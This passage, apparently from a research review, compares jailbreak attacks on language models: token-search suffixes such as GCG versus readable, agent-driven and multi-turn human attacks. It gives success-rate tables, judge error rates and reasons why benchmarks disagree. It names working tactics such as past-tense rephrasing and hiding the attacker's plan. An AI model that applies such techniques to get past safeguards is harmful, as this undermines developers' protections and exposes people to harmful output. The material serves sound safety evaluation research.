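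The usefulness of the answers is harder to compare. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even code that doesn't run. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their top score only to guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Conversational attacks have an advantage by that standard because the attacker can ask for more detail. As an attacker, Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for details after its first success. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped, sometimes because it identified the jailbreak and withdrew on ethical grounds. A suffix attack gets only one reply, and Zhu and colleagues judged most replies to GCG attacks to be failures.

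### Tests that favour token search

HarmBench was the first large comparison, covering 18 attack methods and 33 models. The table gives success rates on its 400 text requests. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. The last column shows results for a fixed set of jailbreaks that people had shared online.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | Shared human jailbreaks |
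|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5% | 53.5% | 51.0% | 66.0% | 39.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| R2D2 | 5.5% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

A quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, and an attack succeeds on these only if the model reproduces the text, which lowers all the success rates. GCG clearly led on Llama 2, the best defended of the first three models. On Vicuna and Zephyr, it was level with AutoDAN or slightly behind. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful output, and it complied with about 65% of the requests when asked directly, so the attacks could not raise that rate much.

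The shared jailbreaks worked poorly on closed models. A late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 33% of the plain requests but only 2.8% of those wrapped in a shared jailbreak. The wrapping made the model more likely to refuse, probably because OpenAI had trained it on well-known examples. These figures show how quickly published jailbreaks stop working, but they are little evidence of how well a person could do by writing a new one.

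Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks more evenly by holding them all to the same fluency limit, adapting each one to it, and counting the arithmetic operations each used. Across ten models, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on an average of 82% of requests, compared with 24% for GCG, 19% for AutoDAN, 13% for PAIR, and 10% for BEAST, a beam search for suffixes. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that discrete optimisation significantly outperforms attacks written by language models, even when the text has to look natural.

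The figures only partly support the claim that token search beats natural-language jailbreaks. The most successful attack is a hybrid, because its random search runs inside a long handwritten template that contributes to its success. GCG, which uses no template, led AutoDAN by only five percentage points overall, and it lost to AutoDAN on Starling (56% against 64%) and on the smallest Gemma 2 model (30% against 50%). BEAST, another token search, came last.

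Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) and Boreiko and colleagues both used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, to write PAIR's prompts. Mazeika and colleagues chose it over the closed models in some of the original methods to save money, and they acknowledge that this may weaken those attacks. Success can depend heavily on the attacker model. When Hagendorff and colleagues tested attackers against the same nine targets, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen often explained its strategy to the target, or abandoned its role and began trying to prevent the jailbreak. PAIR's 13% average therefore partly reflects how well Mixtral performs as an attacker.

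### Tests that favour readable attacks

The order reverses in the last row of the HarmBench table, which covers R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues had trained this model against GCG, and the training held GCG's success rate to 5.5%, but TAP still succeeded on 60.8% of requests. R2D2 would have seemed the most robust model in the study if it had been tested with GCG alone.

Li and colleagues found a much larger gap between human and automated attacks. They tested three defended versions of Llama 3 8B on 240 HarmBench requests. One of the defenses, DERTA, trains a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun.

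| Attack | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, over several turns | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |

The human attackers had less access than GCG, which used the models' gradients. They also broke Cygnet, a closed model with circuit breakers, on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for several automated attacks. Cygnet had looked more robust than the open circuit-breaker model in automated tests but did worse against people, so a ranking of defences by automated attacks may be wrong for human attackers.

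But PAIR also writes readable prompts, and it did hardly better than GCG. The top row differs from the rest because it combined human attackers, several turns and more effort. Li and colleagues say that their results don't show human testing to be superior. The automated attacks ran at default settings and got one turn, while the human attackers could also choose how randomly the model sampled its replies.

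*The Attacker Moves Second* found the same order in 2025. Human contestants broke all 29 shared test cases, while an automated search that also wrote readable text broke 69% of them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note that the reverse happened with images, where simple algorithms broke defences far more effectively than any human could. They tried both kinds of automated attack on only one defence, RPO, where the trained attacker model and GCG performed almost equally well.

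Readable attacks also work on recent closed models. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with a library of jailbreak methods and ten queries per request succeeded on 100% of 50 harmful requests with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. *AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is compatible with this result because an agent can tailor its attack to each request. Neither result shows whether readable attacks work better than token search, because outsiders can't compute gradients on these models.

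### Why the numbers disagree

Two tests of Llama 3.1 8B ranked the same three attacks in opposite orders, so neither test alone settles which kind of attack is stronger. Boreiko and colleagues measured success rates of 10% for GCG without the fluency limit, 4% for PAIR and 2% for AutoDAN. Mia and colleagues measured 0%, 22% and 76% respectively. The tests used different requests and judges, and Mia and colleagues ran the model inside an agent. Boreiko and colleagues also gave every model Llama 2's safety system prompt, which is known to weaken simple attacks.

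Early papers counted a reply as a success unless it contained a stock refusal phrase. Mazeika and colleagues tried this check on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, and it was right only 28% of the time. The result also depends on the reply's length, since a longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase. Changing the length altered measured success rates by up to 30%, and papers did not use a standard length.

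Model judges are better, but they differ. Boreiko and colleagues had two people label 2,000 replies without knowing which attack or model had produced them, and compared six judges with the labels. The HarmBench judge missed 18% of the real successes and wrongly passed 4% of the failures. Llama Guard missed 52% and wrongly passed 8%. Suppose an attack really succeeds half the time. By the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, the first judge would report

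0.82 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 43%

and the second would report 28%. At the other end of the scale, a 4% false-positive rate would produce a measured rate of 4% for an attack that never works. PAIR's scores of 2 to 5% on most of the Llama models in that study could be almost entirely judging errors.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o often counted replies as successes when they covered only part of the request or were harmful but off topic, so people checked every automated success. Hagendorff and colleagues used three judges and report in their 2025 preprint that the judges' scores rose and fell together, but that their agreement on categories was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They decline to compare their success rates with those of other studies because definitions of a jailbreak vary so much.

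Their own headline figure shows what best-of-many scoring can do. The abstract gives an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If every conversation had the same independent chance p of success, the figure would require only

1 − (1 − p)³⁶ = 0.9714, so p ≈ 0.094

or about one conversation in eleven. The rates for single targets, which still combine four attackers, run from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 down to 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet. A reader who saw only the 97% would badly misjudge Claude.

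Unequal resources are the hardest problem to remove. Boreiko and colleagues compare GCG and PAIR by counting arithmetic operations, but nobody has a fair way to convert half an hour of an expert's attention into processor time. A limit on queries would favour people and attacker models, while a limit on money would favour programs.

### The case for simpler objectives

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn et al., 2025) proposes addressing these problems by measuring fewer things at once. A typical jailbreak test mixes two questions: what a model ought to refuse, and whether an attacker can change its behaviour. People disagree about the first, and developers answer it differently, but researchers can study the second without settling it.

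They suggest narrow tasks that a program can check, such as whether the model uses a slur, or how probable an attack makes a chosen harmless reply. They also suggest testing a model trained to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. In that test, as in the brute-force cases, the experimenters know that a solution exists. They also want academics to work on open models, whose versions stay fixed, and to share leaderboards and code.

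They overstate part of their case. They write that model judges are often only slightly more accurate than random guessing, but four of the six judges that Boreiko and colleagues tested agreed with people about 90% of the time. Still, attacks that differ by a few points are hard to compare even with good judges, and a task without a judge avoids this problem.

Schwinn and colleagues also describe the main objection, which is that simple tasks may stop reflecting real harm. For example, defences that resisted tiny changes to pixels later failed against simple changes of colour. People discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models. Automatic attacks had not revealed this. A real attacker also has to get past filters and account monitoring, which a test of one model leaves out.

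*Claudini*'s test with random target tokens is close to what they propose, and its results support both sides. The test showed differences between optimisers that jailbreak rates could not show. But RAILS did no better than guessing on it, yet jailbreaks Llama 2 on most requests, so a researcher who chose attacks by their test scores would have rejected an effective one. Such tasks are useful for improving a search but are a poor way to decide whether a chat model is safe.

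### What explains each gap

Researchers have offered several reasons why one kind of attack lags behind the other: text is discrete, gradients are misleading, getting the model to start with a target opening is a poor goal, filters catch gibberish, and attackers can use meaning to guide readable attacks. These reasons apply to different results.

The failures on the brute-force cases of 2023 came from the search itself. Those cases had exact targets, no filter and no judge, so the only remaining explanations are that tokens are discrete and that gradients are misleading. Discreteness matters more, since image attacks, whose inputs are continuous, always worked on a model with Vicuna's weights. Gradients are misleading, but searches without them did far worse on *Claudini*'s random targets.

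A poor goal explains most of GCG's weakness on Llama 3 and Gemma 2, where AdvPrefix raised its success rate several times over by changing only the target opening. It probably explains much of the reversal on R2D2 as well. Mazeika and colleagues trained that model with two losses for each attacked prompt x,

−log(1 − p(t | x)) and −log p(refusal | x)

where t is GCG's own target opening. If the model gives the opening a probability of 0.9, the first loss is 2.30, and at 0.01 it is only 0.01. Training therefore drives down the very quantity that GCG tries to raise, and Mazeika and colleagues confirmed that GCG could no longer reach a low loss. PAIR and TAP don't care how the reply begins, so the training hindered them much less. The search was at fault too, though, because ADC followed by GCG did much better than GCG alone on the same model.

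Filters explain less of the difference between token search and natural-language jailbreaks than people often assume. They stop suffixes from an ordinary search, but lower the success rate of the searches that Boreiko and colleagues adapted by only a few percentage points on average. In HarmBench, GCG suffixes did worse than TAP prompts on GPT-3.5 because they transferred less well. Filters can't explain that result, since as far as Mazeika and colleagues knew, OpenAI's interface had none.

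The human lead over automated attacks in 2024 needs another explanation, because PAIR also failed and it doesn't search over tokens. Part of the explanation is that people could understand the models' responses. Li and colleagues' testers worked out what triggered each defence and changed their approach. Several noticed that particular words made the circuit-breaker model produce gibberish, so they avoided those words. A program can't learn this from a loss value. Li and colleagues didn't test people who were limited to one message, so it is unknown how much of the lead came from understanding and how much from having several turns.

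Some of the gap between human and automated attacks came from the weakness of the automated attacks at the time. Geisler and colleagues later used a better objective and better starting material to raise GCG's success rate to 50% on a circuit-breaker version of Llama 3. That is close to the 51.7% human attackers had reached, although the requests and judges differed.

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning makes an attacker model effective. When they used DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before it answers, only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. One non-reasoning model is weak evidence, though, and Qwen3 235B mostly failed even though it reasons. An attacker model seems to need to plan and to keep its plan hidden.

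The target can also use a prompt's meaning to recognise an attack. When Hagendorff and colleagues gave the target a standing instruction to refuse if any earlier message had pushed towards harm, only 5 of 900 replies in DeepSeek-R1's conversations were top-scoring. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't told about the instruction, so a better-informed attacker might do more. Natural-language attacks were also weak against Llama 2 in HarmBench, where shared human jailbreaks worked on 0.8% of requests and GCG on 32.5%. A model that has learned to recognise persuasion can still fail on a string that contains none, and token search can find strings that no person would think to write.
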